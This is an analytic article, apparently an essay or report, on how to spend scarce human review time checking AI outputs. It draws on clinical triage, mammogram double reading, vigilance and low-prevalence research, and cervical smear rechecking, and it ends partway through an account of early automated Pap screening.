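# Allocating Scarce Human Review of AI Outputs: Lessons from Clinical Triage

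## What a review budget is and how it can be spent

A review budget is the fixed amount of skilled human time an organisation has for checking outputs or cases. It becomes a constraint wherever an artificial intelligence (AI) system produces work faster than people can check it, whether that work is answers to customers, readings of X-ray images or changes to software. Doctors faced the same shortage long before AI. Screening programmes examine large numbers of mostly healthy people with few specialists to read the images, and ambulance crews have minutes to decide which patients need a specialist hospital. Later diagnoses often show who was ill, so researchers can count the patients each sorting method missed.

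Suppose a service produces 10,000 AI outputs a day, of which 3%, or 300, contain a fault, and its staff can check 500. If they choose those 500 at random, they will check about 15 of the faulty outputs. The other 285 will reach users even if the staff catch every fault they see. A scheme for allocating the review budget has to catch more than 15 faulty outputs a day with the same staff.

In *Flow-by-Flow*, Naito (2026) writes the constraint as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of outputs in a period, L is the reviewer time needed to check one properly, and C is the reviewer time available. At six minutes a check, the service above needs 1,000 hours a day and has 50, which gives a coverage ratio (C divided by V × L) of 5%. The budget is an amount of time, so the number of checks depends on how long each one takes. The same 50 hours allow 500 six-minute checks or 3,000 one-minute checks, though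 the shorter checks will probably catch a smaller share of the faults in the outputs reviewed. Naito also points out that an organisation observes only the faults its reviewers catch. A low count of caught faults is therefore as consistent with poor checking as with a good AI system.

### The three choices

Any scheme settles which cases people review, how many people review each one, and what the reviewer sees of the AI's result.

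Staff can choose cases for review at random, or they can work down from the highest risk score. A risk score is the AI system's estimate of how likely a case is to contain the fault or disease sought, and a case that scores below a chosen threshold is called low-risk. Some schemes use rule-out, in which low-risk cases are classed as normal on the AI's result alone and no human reads them. Others train a deferral rule, which determines whether the AI or a human should decide each case. An organisation that wants to know its error rate must also reserve some reviews for an audit sample of randomly chosen cases.

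Assigning more readers to each case makes the review more thorough but reduces the number of cases that can be reviewed. Many breast-screening programmes use double reading, in which two people judge the same case. The staff in the example could double-read 250 outputs in the time it takes to read 500 once, which is worthwhile only if first readers miss a lot.

The display can show reviewers the AI's result from the start or only after they have judged the case. This choice can change how many faults they find, and it may not require extra staff.

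### Triage in emergency and trauma care

Triage means quickly assessing cases to decide which get scarce attention first, or at all. Over 70% of US emergency departments use the Emergency Severity Index, a five-level scale. A nurse takes the patient's vital signs, judges how urgent the condition is and how many kinds of resource (blood tests, scans, intravenous drugs) the patient will need, and assigns a level from I, the most critically ill, to V. *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* (Sax, Warton et al., 2023) compared the assigned levels with the care patients then received, across 5.3 million visits to 21 hospitals in northern California. Nurses had given 3.3% of patients too low a priority (undertriage) and 28.9% too high a priority (overtriage). No triage system could have avoided all of these errors, because the researchers assessed the nurses' ratings knowing how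 each visit ended.

Trauma care sets explicit targets for the two errors. *National guideline for the field triage of injured patients* (Newgard, Fischer and colleagues, 2022) gives the criteria US ambulance crews use to choose between a trauma centre and an ordinary hospital. The target for undertriage, the percentage of seriously injured patients whom crews take to non-trauma hospitals, is at most 5%. The target for overtriage, the percentage of patients with minor to moderate injuries whom crews take to trauma centres unnecessarily, is at most 35%.

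The targets differ so much because the harms do. An overtriaged patient occupies a bed and a team that someone else might have used, while an undertriaged patient may die. One study that the guideline cites found 20% lower in-hospital mortality among seriously injured adults treated in top-level trauma centres. The two rates move in opposite directions, so keeping misses low means accepting many false alarms. But AAST, the American trauma surgeons' association, warns that extreme overtriage can overwhelm a system until it no longer cares for patients effectively.

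Trauma systems fall well short of their targets for undertriage, the more serious error. Newgard and colleagues cite a systematic review that found undertriage rates of 14% to 34% and overtriage rates of 12% to 31%. According to *Efficacy of the Protocol for Trauma Team Activation in Taipei*, no inclusive trauma system meets either the US undertriage limit of 5% or the Dutch limit of 10% while keeping overtriage acceptable.

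Such percentages depend heavily on the denominator. Tillmann, Nathens and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Accuracy and the 2015 Field Trauma Triage Criteria Update*, followed 281,268 injured patients in Ontario and found 63.5% undertriage and 12.3% overtriage. The overtriage figure is the share of all patients with minor injuries who went directly to a trauma centre. Those same 28,494 people made up 52.9% of all patients who came directly to the trauma centres. Similarly, the 3.3% undertriage that Sax and colleagues report for emergency departments is a share of all visits, most of which were not critical. Among critically ill patients alone, the index missed about a third.

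### The basic measures

In *ESR Essentials*, the European Society of Medical Imaging Informatics gives the example of approved software that looks for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung, on scans that doctors ordered for other reasons. The software's sensitivity is 94% and its specificity is 95%, and 3% of the scans show a clot. For 10,000 scans, those rates give the following counts.

| Measure | Meaning | In 10,000 scans |
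|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | Share of cases in a group that contain the fault or disease sought | 300 scans show a clot (3%) |
| Sensitivity | Share of true faults that the check catches | The software flags 282 of the 300 (94%) |
| Specificity | Share of sound cases that the check correctly passes | It passes 9,215 of 9,700 clear scans (95%) |
| False omission rate | Share of cases passed as normal that in fact contain a fault | 18 of the 9,233 scans it passes show a clot (0.2%) |

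The software also flags 485 clear scans, so 63% of its 767 flags are false alarms. A staff with time for 500 checks could not read all the flagged scans. The false omission rate is 0.2%, in large part because few scans show clots. Software that flagged nothing would have a rate of only 3%. The 18 missed scans are 6% of all the scans with clots.

The low prevalence effect is the tendency to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the ordinary work of a hospital's radiologists over nine months, slowly enough that only about 1% of cases had cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six of them later read the same 100 cases in one laboratory session, where half the cases had cancer, they missed 12%. The radiologists also knew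 that the second reading was an experiment, but many laboratory studies have found the same pattern. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that when targets were rare, people required more evidence before answering "present", while their ability to tell targets from non-targets did not reliably change. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, so the average probably overstates the effect somewhat. If part of a review budget goes to a pile of only low-risk cases, reviewers are therefore likely to miss a larger share of the faults in that pile.

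Automation bias means following a machine's wrong advice, or failing to act because the machine gave no alert. A doctor who prescribes a wrong dose because software suggested it makes what *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* calls a commission error. Overlooking a clot because no alert appeared is an omission error. Omission errors matter most for cases that look easy. *MDEF-AI*, a framework for evaluating clinical AI, describes clinicians' tendency to treat a low risk score or a missing alert as active reassurance.

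Automation complacency means checking a machine's output less carefully because it is usually right. An editor who reads fifty AI summaries line by line, finds nothing wrong and then skims the next fifty has become complacent, even if no summary has misled anyone yet.

### Three meanings of "easy"

Proposals to leave easy cases to the AI tend to conflate three properties. A case can have a low risk score, meaning that the patient probably does not have the disease. The AI can have high confidence, meaning that it assigns its answer a high probability of being right. Or an error can have minor consequences.

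Consider a scan on which the software puts the chance of a clot at 2%. The score is low, and the software is 98% confident in the answer "no clot". But a missed clot can kill, so the case is easy in two senses and not in the third. A scan with a score of 97% has high risk and almost the same confidence, and an error there may cost little if a doctor looks again before starting treatment. (All of this assumes that the scores are calibrated, so that about 2 in every 100 scans scored at 2% really do show a clot.)

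Which cases deserve review depends on the harm each kind of error would do as well as the AI's confidence. Suppose a missed disease does five times as much harm as a false alarm. Treating is then the better choice whenever the chance of disease exceeds one in six. The AI is most uncertain about a patient with a 50% chance of disease, but a reviewer would have to lower that estimate below one in six to change the decision. For a patient at 16%, the AI is 84% confident that there is no disease, yet raising the estimate slightly would change the decision to treatment.

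Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, rank cases by how much human review is expected to improve the action taken. They tested the ranking with an X-ray classifier and five radiologists' existing readings of 500 chest images for five conditions. When a miss was treated as five times as bad as a false alarm and the budget covered 20% of cases, their ranking gained 0.191 units per case over no review, where one unit is the harm of one false alarm. Ranking by the AI's uncertainty gained 0.149, and random choice gained 0.109. When false alarms were the worse error, ranking by uncertainty gained nothing. A much simpler method, ranking cases by their distance from the action threshold, gained 0.189 in the first comparison, so most of the benefit came from knowing the relative harm of the two errors. The tests used the majority vote of the other four radiologists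 as the correct answer, and no clinic has yet routed its reviews this way.

### The value of a minute of review

A basic rule brings these considerations together:

**Value per minute = (chance the output is wrong × chance the reviewer corrects it × cost of the error − expected harm from overturning a correct output) ÷ minutes of review**

The subtracted term is the chance that the output is right, multiplied by the chance that the reviewer wrongly changes it, multiplied by the resulting harm. We can see how the rule behaves by using invented figures.

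| | Output A | Output B | Output C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance the output is wrong | 30% | 10% | 0.5% |
| Chance the reviewer corrects it | 20% | 90% | 70% |
| Cost of the error | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Chance of overturning a correct output | 5% | 2% | 2% |
| Harm from overturning it | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Minutes of review | 10 | 3 | 3 |
| Value per minute | 0.53 | 2.88 | −0.02 |

Output B has a third of A's risk, but each minute spent reviewing it is worth more than five times as much because the reviewer can usually fix it, and quickly. Reviewing C does slightly more harm than good. But if the harm from an error in C were 1,000 instead of 100, each minute of review would be worth 1.03, about twice as much as for A. A low risk score alone is therefore not enough reason to leave an output unreviewed.

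Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, tested a similar formula, without the subtracted term, on 720 answers to questions about financial tables and scientific claims, half of them deliberately wrong. With time to review 144, ranking by risk and ranking by value caught almost the same number of wrong answers. But about 102 of the answers selected by value could be repaired directly from the available evidence, against about 43 of those selected by risk. The value ranking also left every answer that overstated the scope of its evidence unread, and more of the severe errors remained overall. The researchers set the repairability of each error type themselves, so the result shows that the choice of ranking can matter but is weak evidence of how much it would matter with real reviewers.

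An organisation can also turn the rule into a threshold. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) shows that review pays only when the chance of error exceeds the error rate left after review plus the ratio of review cost to error cost. If a review costs £5 and leaves 1% of fields wrong, the threshold is a 3.5% chance of error for a field where an error costs £200. It rises to 26% where an error costs £20, so the two fields need different confidence cut-offs.

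The rule applies to checks that correct individual outputs. Checks used to estimate averages need a different split. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (Ye, Lyu and Tao, 2026) divides them across tasks by importance, cost and the uncertainty that remains after the AI's prediction.

The hardest quantity to estimate is the chance that the reviewer corrects the error. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) assumes, for simplicity, that reviewers are always right, which makes the subtracted term zero and means no review can do harm. But real reviewers do overturn sound results. The radiologists whom Evans and colleagues studied called 20% of the cancer-free test cases abnormal during their ordinary work. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of checks on US food-aid payments, models missed corrections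 more realistically. It assumes that the AI has an 80% chance of flagging a detectable error and the reviewer has an 80% chance of correcting a flagged one, so AI-directed review fixes only 64% of the detectable errors, and the failed corrections still take up time.

Even a realistic constant success rate would be misleading, because the reviewer's success depends on how the scheme spends the budget. It varies with how common defects are among the reviewed outputs, as the mammogram experiment suggests, and with the effort spent on each output. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) reports an experiment in which an AI reviewer checking AI drafts caught none of the planted defects with no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three and all of them with nine. The first lookup helped far more than later ones did on average, which favours brief checks of many outputs, at least for a reviewer of that kind.

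A heavier workload also leads reviewers to check less, which is not always useful. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) models reviewers who must also clear a queue. Each minute spent on one draft delays the others, so the reviewers sensibly leave more drafts unread as the queue grows. In one of its calculations, as risky drafts become more common, the chance of error at which reviewers check a draft at all rises from about 11% to 33%. These reviewers check less as the drafts get worse even though they weigh their time correctly. The model has not been fitted to a real workplace.

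## Two radiologists for every mammogram

The simplest way to allocate review is to give every case the same scrutiny. In breast screening, for example, European guidelines recommend that two readers examine every mammogram, however normal it looks.

England's National Health Service (NHS) invites women aged 50 to 70 for a mammogram, an X-ray examination of the breasts, every three years. Two readers study the four images separately, and each decides whether to recall the woman for further tests, such as ultrasound and biopsy. If neither reader wants to recall her, she receives a normal result. If they disagree, the case goes to arbitration, where a third reader or a small group decides. Some centres also arbitrate cases that both readers want to recall, to limit recalls. Every reader must read at least 5,000 women's mammograms a year. Only about half of readers are radiologists, and most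 of the others are radiographers with advanced training.

Nearly all of this effort goes into mammograms of women without cancer. In *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021) counted 9,656 cancers found among 1,119,191 women at 43 English centres, a rate of 0.86%.

Programmes differ mainly in how they settle disagreements. In Norway, each reader scores the probability of cancer on a five-point scale, and a consensus meeting discusses every mammogram that either reader scored 2 or higher, according to *Screening-detected breast cancers* (2009). In the United States, a single radiologist usually reads each mammogram, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Does double reading mammography make sense?*

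### What the second reader adds

*Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening* (2018), led by Sian Taylor-Phillips, used a year of routine records for 805,206 women at 33 English centres. First readers wanted to recall 4.76% of the women for further tests. At least one of the two readers wanted to recall 6.19%, but arbitrators turned down about a third of those recalls, which left 4.08%. The centres found 7,055 cancers, including 627 (8.9%) that only the second reader had spotted. Double reading with arbitration therefore found more cancers than the first readers' decisions would have, and sent fewer women for tests.

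The two readings have very different yields. The last row of this table assumes 69 seconds per woman, the average measured for first readings in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024).

| | First reader | Added by the second reader |
|---|---|---|
| Women the reader wanted to recall | 38,295 | 11,562 |
| Cancers found | 6,428 | 627 |
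| Cancers per 100 of those women | 17 | 5 |
| Readings per cancer found | 125 | 1,284 |
| Reading time per cancer found | 2.4 hours | 25 hours |

Half of the reading time thus goes to a second reading that finds about 9% of the cancers. This may still be worthwhile, since 25 hours of a specialist's time is not much if it saves a life. But a minute of second reading, spread evenly over all women, finds about a tenth as many cancers as a minute of first reading.

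The comparison with single reading is hypothetical, because every woman in the study had two readers. Yee's *Does double reading improve breast cancer screening?* reports the researchers' caution that a lone reader might not behave like a first reader working in a team. Arbitration may also have missed cancers that the records don't show. If arbitrators overruled a first reader's decision to recall a woman, she had no further tests, so any cancer she had would not appear among the 7,055.

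It is also unclear how much finding the extra cancers helps women. Of the cancers that only the second reader spotted, 30.5% were ductal carcinoma in situ (abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts), against 22.0% of the rest. The invasive cancers among them were smaller, averaging 14.2 mm against 16.7 mm, and tended to be lower grade. Finding a small cancer early may spare a woman harsher treatment later, but it may also be overdiagnosis, the detection of a cancer that would never have harmed her. Researchers at the University of Warwick have set out to link screening records with cancer and death registers, partly to learn whether the second reader changed the women's outcomes.

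Dutch figures suggest that the second reader accounts for the gain in detection, and arbitration for the fall in recalls. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* covers a Dutch region that did not arbitrate. The second reader raised detection there from 6.2 to 7.0 cancers per 1,000 screens, almost the same gain as England's 0.8 per 1,000. But the Dutch recall rate rose from 3.0% to 3.6%.

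A second opinion is less useful if the second reader simply follows the first. At many English centres, second readers can see what the first reader decided, and Cooper and colleagues compared them with second readers who could not. When the first reader had recalled a woman, second readers disagreed 38.6% of the time if the decision was hidden and 33.0% if it was visible. When the first reader had not recalled her, hiding the decision made almost no difference. So the main effect of seeing the first decision is that some disputed recalls become agreed ones, which usually skip arbitration.

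Centres that hid the first reader's decision from the second had a slightly lower final recall rate (3.96% against 4.16%), with no clear difference in cancers found. Part of the gap in recall must reflect other differences between the centres, because first readers at these centres also recalled fewer women, and a first reader has no earlier decision to copy. In a Dutch study that Cooper and colleagues cite, again without arbitration, the programme caught 83% of cancers when the first decision was hidden and 76% when it was visible.

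### A trial of fatigue

Double reading would be more useful if the two readers were alert at different times. During the Second World War, researchers noticed that radar operators detected fewer submarines after about half an hour on watch. Many laboratory experiments have since found the same pattern, called the vigilance decrement. In England, the two readers usually work through a batch of mammograms in the same order, so if their attention fades, both will be least alert for the same women. Reversing the order for one reader would mean that at least one of them was still alert for the women at each end of the batch.

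*Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings* (Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues, 2016) reports CO-OPS, a randomised trial of this idea. The trial ran for a year at each of 46 English screening centres and included 1,194,147 women. Their mammograms were examined by 360 readers in 37,688 batches, with a median of 35 women per batch. Just before a reader opened a batch, the software randomly assigned it to one of four arrangements. In two, both readers viewed the batch in the same order, either forwards or backwards, and in the other two they viewed it in opposite orders. Because some same-order batches also ran backwards, readers could not tell from the order which group a batch belonged to.

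The change made no detectable difference. Readers found cancer in 0.88% of women in the opposite-order group and 0.87% in the same-order group. Recall rates were 4.14% and 4.17% respectively, and the two readers disagreed on 3.43% and 3.48% of women. The researchers designed the trial to detect a gain of one cancer per 2,000 women, or 0.05 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.02 to 0.04 points, so a gain of that size is unlikely. About 13% of women in the opposite-order group did not have their mammograms read as planned, which would have diluted a real effect only slightly.

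The trial also showed why the remedy failed. First readers were about as likely to find a cancer in the 40th woman of a batch as in the first, so there was no measurable drop in detection for the second reader to make up for. First readers did become more selective about recalls, recalling 6.4% of women at the start of a batch and 4.6% at the 40th.

A batch takes only 20 to 30 minutes, perhaps too short for fatigue to build up. The 2024 analysis therefore combined batches that readers had completed without a break and tracked performance over up to 200 women, which took most readers more than two hours. As they read on, recall rates fell from 4.66% to 3.24% and the average reading time fell from 74 to 55 seconds. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues report no significant loss of detection and recommend letting readers choose their own breaks.

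Their estimate is still consistent with a modest decline in detection. The odds of finding a cancer fell by 0.2% for every five additional women, which compounds to a fall of about 8% over 200 women, with a confidence interval from a 21% fall to a 3% rise. They also discuss a Norwegian study of 610,104 women, in which the number of cancers detected fell by about 5% over the first 100 cases.

Reversing the reading order could not have revealed tiredness that lasts all day, because such tiredness would have affected both groups in the trial equally. But the cancer detection rate was 0.85% both in readers' first batches of the day and in later ones. Fatigue within a working session therefore looks like a minor cause of missed cancers in English screening. This may not hold for other kinds of checking, because these readers set their own pace and a mammogram, unlike a blip on a radar screen,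 stays in view until the reader has finished.

### Why readers miss rare cancers

In the 2024 analysis, screening found cancer in 8,761 women. Another 2,046 had an interval cancer, meaning one diagnosed after a negative screen and before the next was due, so interval cancers were 19% of the total. By comparison, two readers would together miss only 1% of cancers if they were equally skilled and their misses were unrelated. This estimate assumes that each misses about 10%, because the second reader adds about one cancer for every ten that the first finds.

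Some of these cancers had grown since the screen or did not show on the images. But *Why we still miss breast cancers* (Chotai, Gadwal and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly half of missed breast cancers are visible in retrospect on earlier images. The two readers evidently overlook many of the same cancers. This must be partly because some cancers are hard for anyone to see. It may also be because both readers are looking for something they rarely find.

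In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner tested the effect of rarity by asking volunteers to search displays for a target and varying only how often it appeared. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* reports that the volunteers missed 7% of targets when half of the displays contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when only one in a hundred did. Earlier clinical studies had also found lower detection rates for lung clots and wrist fractures when these were less common in the set of images.

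The mammogram experiment by Evans and colleagues extends the finding to specialists, who missed 30% of cancers in the clinic but 12% in a laboratory session where cancers were more common. Fourteen radiologists shared the clinical readings, with each test case going to only one of them, and together they missed 15 of the 50 cancers. In the laboratory, all six participants found seven of those 15, and at least one participant found each of the other eight. The seven that all six found were plainly visible. The other eight may have been harder to see, since six readers had six chances to spot each one.

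The experiment's weakness is that the clinic and the laboratory differed in more than prevalence. The researchers argue that motivation is unlikely to explain the result, since radiologists should try harder when they believe a real patient's health is at stake. They also explain that a cleaner test is impossible because radiologists would notice at once if half of their patients had cancer, and nobody could sit through the thousands of normal images that a realistic laboratory test would need.

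Wolfe and a colleague, Van Wert, later proposed an explanation that divides a search into two kinds of decision. Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota (2025) describe it in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. A reader looks at one region of the image after another and decides whether each is suspicious enough to report. The amount of evidence they require is the decision criterion. The reader must also decide when to stop looking, and that point is the quitting threshold. When targets are rare, people require more evidence and stop sooner, so they dismiss some cancers after looking straight at them and never reach others.

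The shift in criterion is reasonable in itself. Signal detection theory, the standard mathematics of such decisions, gives the best rule for someone who wants to minimise the total harm from errors. The person should report a target when

**(probability of this evidence if a target is present ÷ probability of it if none is) > ((1 − prevalence) ÷ prevalence) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)**

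At 50% prevalence the first term on the right is 1, and at 1% prevalence it is 99. A person who weighs the two errors equally should therefore demand evidence 99 times as strong in the second case. Demanding stronger evidence for rarer things is sensible in everyday life, such as when someone thinks they have seen a flying saucer. In cancer screening, a miss does far more harm than a false alarm, which should lower the criterion, but radiologists who bring the everyday habit to screening may not lower it enough.

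The same theory allows a rough test of whether a change of criterion explains the whole mammogram result. In this theory, d′ measures the ability to tell cancer from normal tissue. It equals z(share of cancers found) − z(share of normal cases flagged), where z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve. In the clinic, the radiologists found 70% of cancers and flagged 20% of normal cases, which gives a d′ of 1.37. In the laboratory, they found 88% and flagged 27%, which gives 1.79. If only the criterion had changed, d′ would have stayed at 1.37 and the laboratory miss rate would have been about 23%, not 12%. By this calculation, the criterion explains about 7 of the 18 percentage points by which the miss rate fell. Longer searching could explain the rest, but so could other differences between the two settings, or chance, since there were only 50 cases of each kind. The pooled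 laboratory experiments of Caruso and colleagues found no reliable change in this ability, which gives the criterion a larger role.

There are other explanations besides early quitting. Some psychologists think that people in fast laboratory tasks get so used to pressing the "absent" key that they press it before they can stop themselves. That could hardly explain how a radiologist misses a tumour during a reading that lasts half a minute or more. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026), a study of 60 members of the public, attributes the misses mainly to drifting attention. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* rejects the early-quitting explanation for moving displays.

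### Attempts to reduce the effect

Making readers slow down does not help them find more rare targets, which suggests that giving up too soon does not fully explain their misses. In 2007 Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including forced delays and having two people search together. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only one that raised detection of rare targets was short bursts in which targets were common and people learned whether each answer was right. The bursts also produced more false alarms.

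Kunar and colleagues read the 2007 results on paired searching more favourably, and cite a 2021 laboratory experiment in which double reading reduced misses. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* tested planting known cancers among the ordinary cases, which can also be used to measure reviewers, and found no better sensitivity than with double screening. Accurate computer prompts also reduce the effect, but wrong prompts make people miss more.

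*Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that people detected rare targets faster and more accurately when finding them earned a larger reward than finding common ones. But prevalence had a stronger influence than reward when the two favored different targets.

Kunar and colleagues ran five experiments to test whether motivation without money would work. The participants had no training in reading mammograms. In four of the experiments, they searched 500 mammograms, 20 of which contained a cancerous mass that the researchers had pasted in, a prevalence of 4%. Each condition had 20 participants.

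In the first experiment, some participants read after each block of images that they were missing about 40% of the cancers, while most people missed 20%. Both figures were invented. These participants went on to miss fewer cancers than a group who received no feedback, but they also raised more false alarms. They spent longer on cancer-free images before passing them, and their d′ did not reliably change. Participants who read that they were doing better than average performed no differently from those without feedback, although they rated their own effort highest. In the second experiment, the false feedback was critical of both kinds of error. False alarms rose, and misses did not reliably fall.

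In the next two experiments, some participants were asked to sign a pledge to search as well as they could. The pledge reduced misses when people looked for a letter T among Ls but had no detectable effect on misses in mammograms. In the last experiment, participants who read a passage about the lives at stake missed fewer cancers than those who read a neutral description of breast screening, with no detectable rise in false alarms.

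This last result is the most useful, since no screening service could keep lying to its readers about their error rates. It is also the hardest to transfer, because the masses were easy to recognise once a participant looked at them, and professional readers presumably already know that lives are at stake. The first experiment shows more generally that a few lines of text can shift a reviewer's criterion within a session, which reduces one kind of error but increases the other.

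### What sorting does to the two piles

Triage changes prevalence by design. An AI system that sorts cases well leaves few faults in the low-risk pile, where reviewers are likely to miss a larger share of them, and puts the rest in the high-risk pile, where the same reviewers should do better.

Suppose 80 of 10,000 mammograms show cancer, and the AI puts 64 of those 80 in the tenth it rates riskiest. One person reads every mammogram. The miss rates below are assumptions, loosely based on Wolfe's laboratory figures.

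| | Unsorted | High-risk pile | Low-risk pile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms | 10,000 | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| Cancers | 80 | 64 | 16 |
| Prevalence | 0.8% | 6.4% | 0.18% |
| Assumed miss rate | 30% | 20% | 40% |
| Cancers missed | 24 | 13 | 6 |
| Readings per cancer found | 179 | 20 | 938 |

Sorting reduces missed cancers from 24 to 19 with no extra readings, because most of the cancers are now in a pile where the reader performs better. Reading the low-risk pile turns up few cancers, mainly because few are there and only slightly because the reader misses a larger share of them (the low prevalence effect). Even if the miss rate there had stayed at 30%, finding one cancer would have taken about 800 readings. Scarcity and the higher miss rate are both reasons to read the low-risk pile less, as schemes that give such cases a single reader do.

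Experiments have shown the effect of rarity itself, mostly at prevalences between 1% and 50%. Its effect on sorted piles is an inference, because none of these experiments sorted cases by risk and the prevalences in the example's two piles span a much lower range, from 0.18% to 6.4%. The 40% miss rate is an extrapolation below the lowest prevalence that Wolfe tested in 2005. A higher criterion in the low-risk pile should at least lead to fewer false alarms there, and there should be more in the high-risk pile.

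The cancers in the low-risk pile also differ from the others because they are the ones the AI failed to recognise. If radiologists find the same cancers difficult, the miss rate in that pile will rise for a reason unrelated to prevalence. In a real programme it would be hard to separate this effect from the effect of low prevalence.

The effect may depend largely on how the service presents the cases. If it mixes the two piles in one list and hides the scores, the reader sees cancer as often as before, and neither the gain nor the loss should appear. If it separates the piles or displays the scores, the reader knows what to expect. Recall rates drifted during the English reading sessions, which suggests that a reader's criterion can shift within an hour, so even a morning of low-risk cases might be enough to change it.

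Raising the share of faults in a pile may also do little to help reviewers catch unusual ones, because people seem to respond to how often each kind of target appears. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game whose players look for 78 kinds of banned item in luggage. They spotted 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

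## Cervical smears and the slides that no one reads

Laboratories that screen for cervical cancer had to decide how to recheck slides long before modern AI, and they chose cheaper methods than the double reading used for mammograms. In a Pap test, a nurse or doctor takes cells from the cervix, and a laboratory puts them on a glass slide. A trained reader then spends about five minutes searching the slide under a microscope for abnormal cells. *MAVARIC* (Kitchener, Blanks and colleagues, 2011) reports that England screened 3.6 million women in 2008–9 and that about 6.7% had an abnormal result. Senior staff check every slide that a reader thinks is abnormal, but if the reader wrongly passes a slide as negative, the woman may not have another test for three to five years.

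### A full check of a tenth or a brief look at all

Misread smears led to deaths from cervical cancer in the United States in the late 1980s and prompted Congress to pass a law on laboratory standards in 1988, according to Scientific American (2009). CDC's *Regulations for Implementing the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988* (1992), a summary by the US public health agency, describes the resulting rules. Laboratories must re-examine a random sample of at least 10% of the slides that each reader has called negative, including some from women at high risk. Nobody may read more than 100 slides in 24 hours. When a woman has a high-grade lesion, the laboratory must re-examine all her available negative slides from the previous five years.

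In Britain, the second check was a brief look at every negative slide. *Technological advances*, a review of the Welsh screening programme, dates the proposal for a 60-second "rapid review" to 1995. By 1999 all laboratories in Wales and 96% of those in England used the method, although the time they spent on each slide varied. At least two laboratories in Wales mixed in slides known to be abnormal to test their reviewers.

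Even a perfect recheck of a random tenth would leave about nine-tenths of the missed abnormalities undiscovered. A brief look at every slide has no such ceiling, but the reviewer will overlook more on each one. For a given amount of staff time, the brief look finds more if

**(share of missed slides a brief look catches ÷ share a full check catches) > (minutes for a brief look ÷ minutes for a full check)**

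Arbyn and Schenck (2000), in *Detection of false negative Pap smears by rapid reviewing*, pooled 14 studies of the brief look, which found additional abnormalities in 0.18% of the slides reviewed and high-grade lesions in 0.02%. Using seven reports on full rechecks, they estimated that the brief look would find 4.7 times as many abnormal slides, and 7.9 times as many high-grade ones, as fully rechecking a random 10%. The table applies these figures to 10,000 negative slides. The hours assume 5.35 minutes per slide for a full check and 1.65 for a brief look, roughly the times that Kitchener and colleagues later measured in Manchester.

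| | Full check of a random 10% | Brief look at every slide |
|---|---|---|
| Slides reviewed | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Reviewer time | 89 hours | 275 hours |
| Abnormal slides found | 3.8 | 18 |
| High-grade slides found | 0.25 | 2 |
| Hours per abnormal slide found | 23 | 15 |
| Hours per high-grade slide found | 350 | 140 |

The brief look finds far more abnormal slides, but it takes three times as many hours in total. If the laboratory spent the same 275 hours on full checks, it could cover about 3,080 slides and find roughly 12 abnormal ones, including 0.8 high-grade. The brief look would still find about 1.5 times as many abnormal slides and 2.6 times as many high-grade ones. False alarms reduce this advantage slightly, because staff must spend another 20 to 25 hours examining the 200 to 300 flagged slides. The advantage would be larger at the original 60 seconds a slide.

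The pooled figures imply that laboratories would find about 38 abnormal slides if they fully rechecked all 10,000. With the brief look, they would find 47% as many in 31% of the time. They would find 79% as many slides with high-grade lesions, so most of the abnormal slides they would miss are less serious.

Other evidence also indicates that a brief look catches serious disease more reliably than milder abnormalities. Arbyn, Schenck and colleagues (2003), in *Metaanalysis of the accuracy of rapid prescreening relative to full screening*, pooled six studies in which reviewers glanced at each slide before its full reading. They caught 65% of all abnormalities and 86% of high-grade ones. They caught more when they took longer and fewer when their workload was heavier. These rates are probably higher than in rapid review because the abnormal slides in rapid review are ones that a first reader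 has already missed. The low prevalence effect may contribute too, since abnormal slides are much rarer among those that a reader has already passed.

A random recheck can estimate how often each reader makes mistakes, but brief looks can do this too. *Surrogate indicators of sensitivity in gynecologic cytology* describes how a laboratory at McGill University in Montreal looked at 51,792 routine smears for 45 to 90 seconds each before full reading and used the results to measure each reader's sensitivity.

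### Machines that could clear a slide

In the 1990s, companies began selling machines that scanned slides for abnormal cells. In September 1995, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved NeoPath's AutoPap for rechecking smears that people had already read. NeoPath also wanted laboratories to use the machine first, so that people would not have to read every slide. The Gray Sheet's *In Brief* reports that an FDA advisory panel recommended against this use in September 1996 and asked for prospective studies. After NeoPath supplied more data, the panel voted 8–0 for approval with conditions, according to The Gray Sheet's *NeoPath AutoPap Automated Pap Smear Analyzer Recommended for Primary Screening*.

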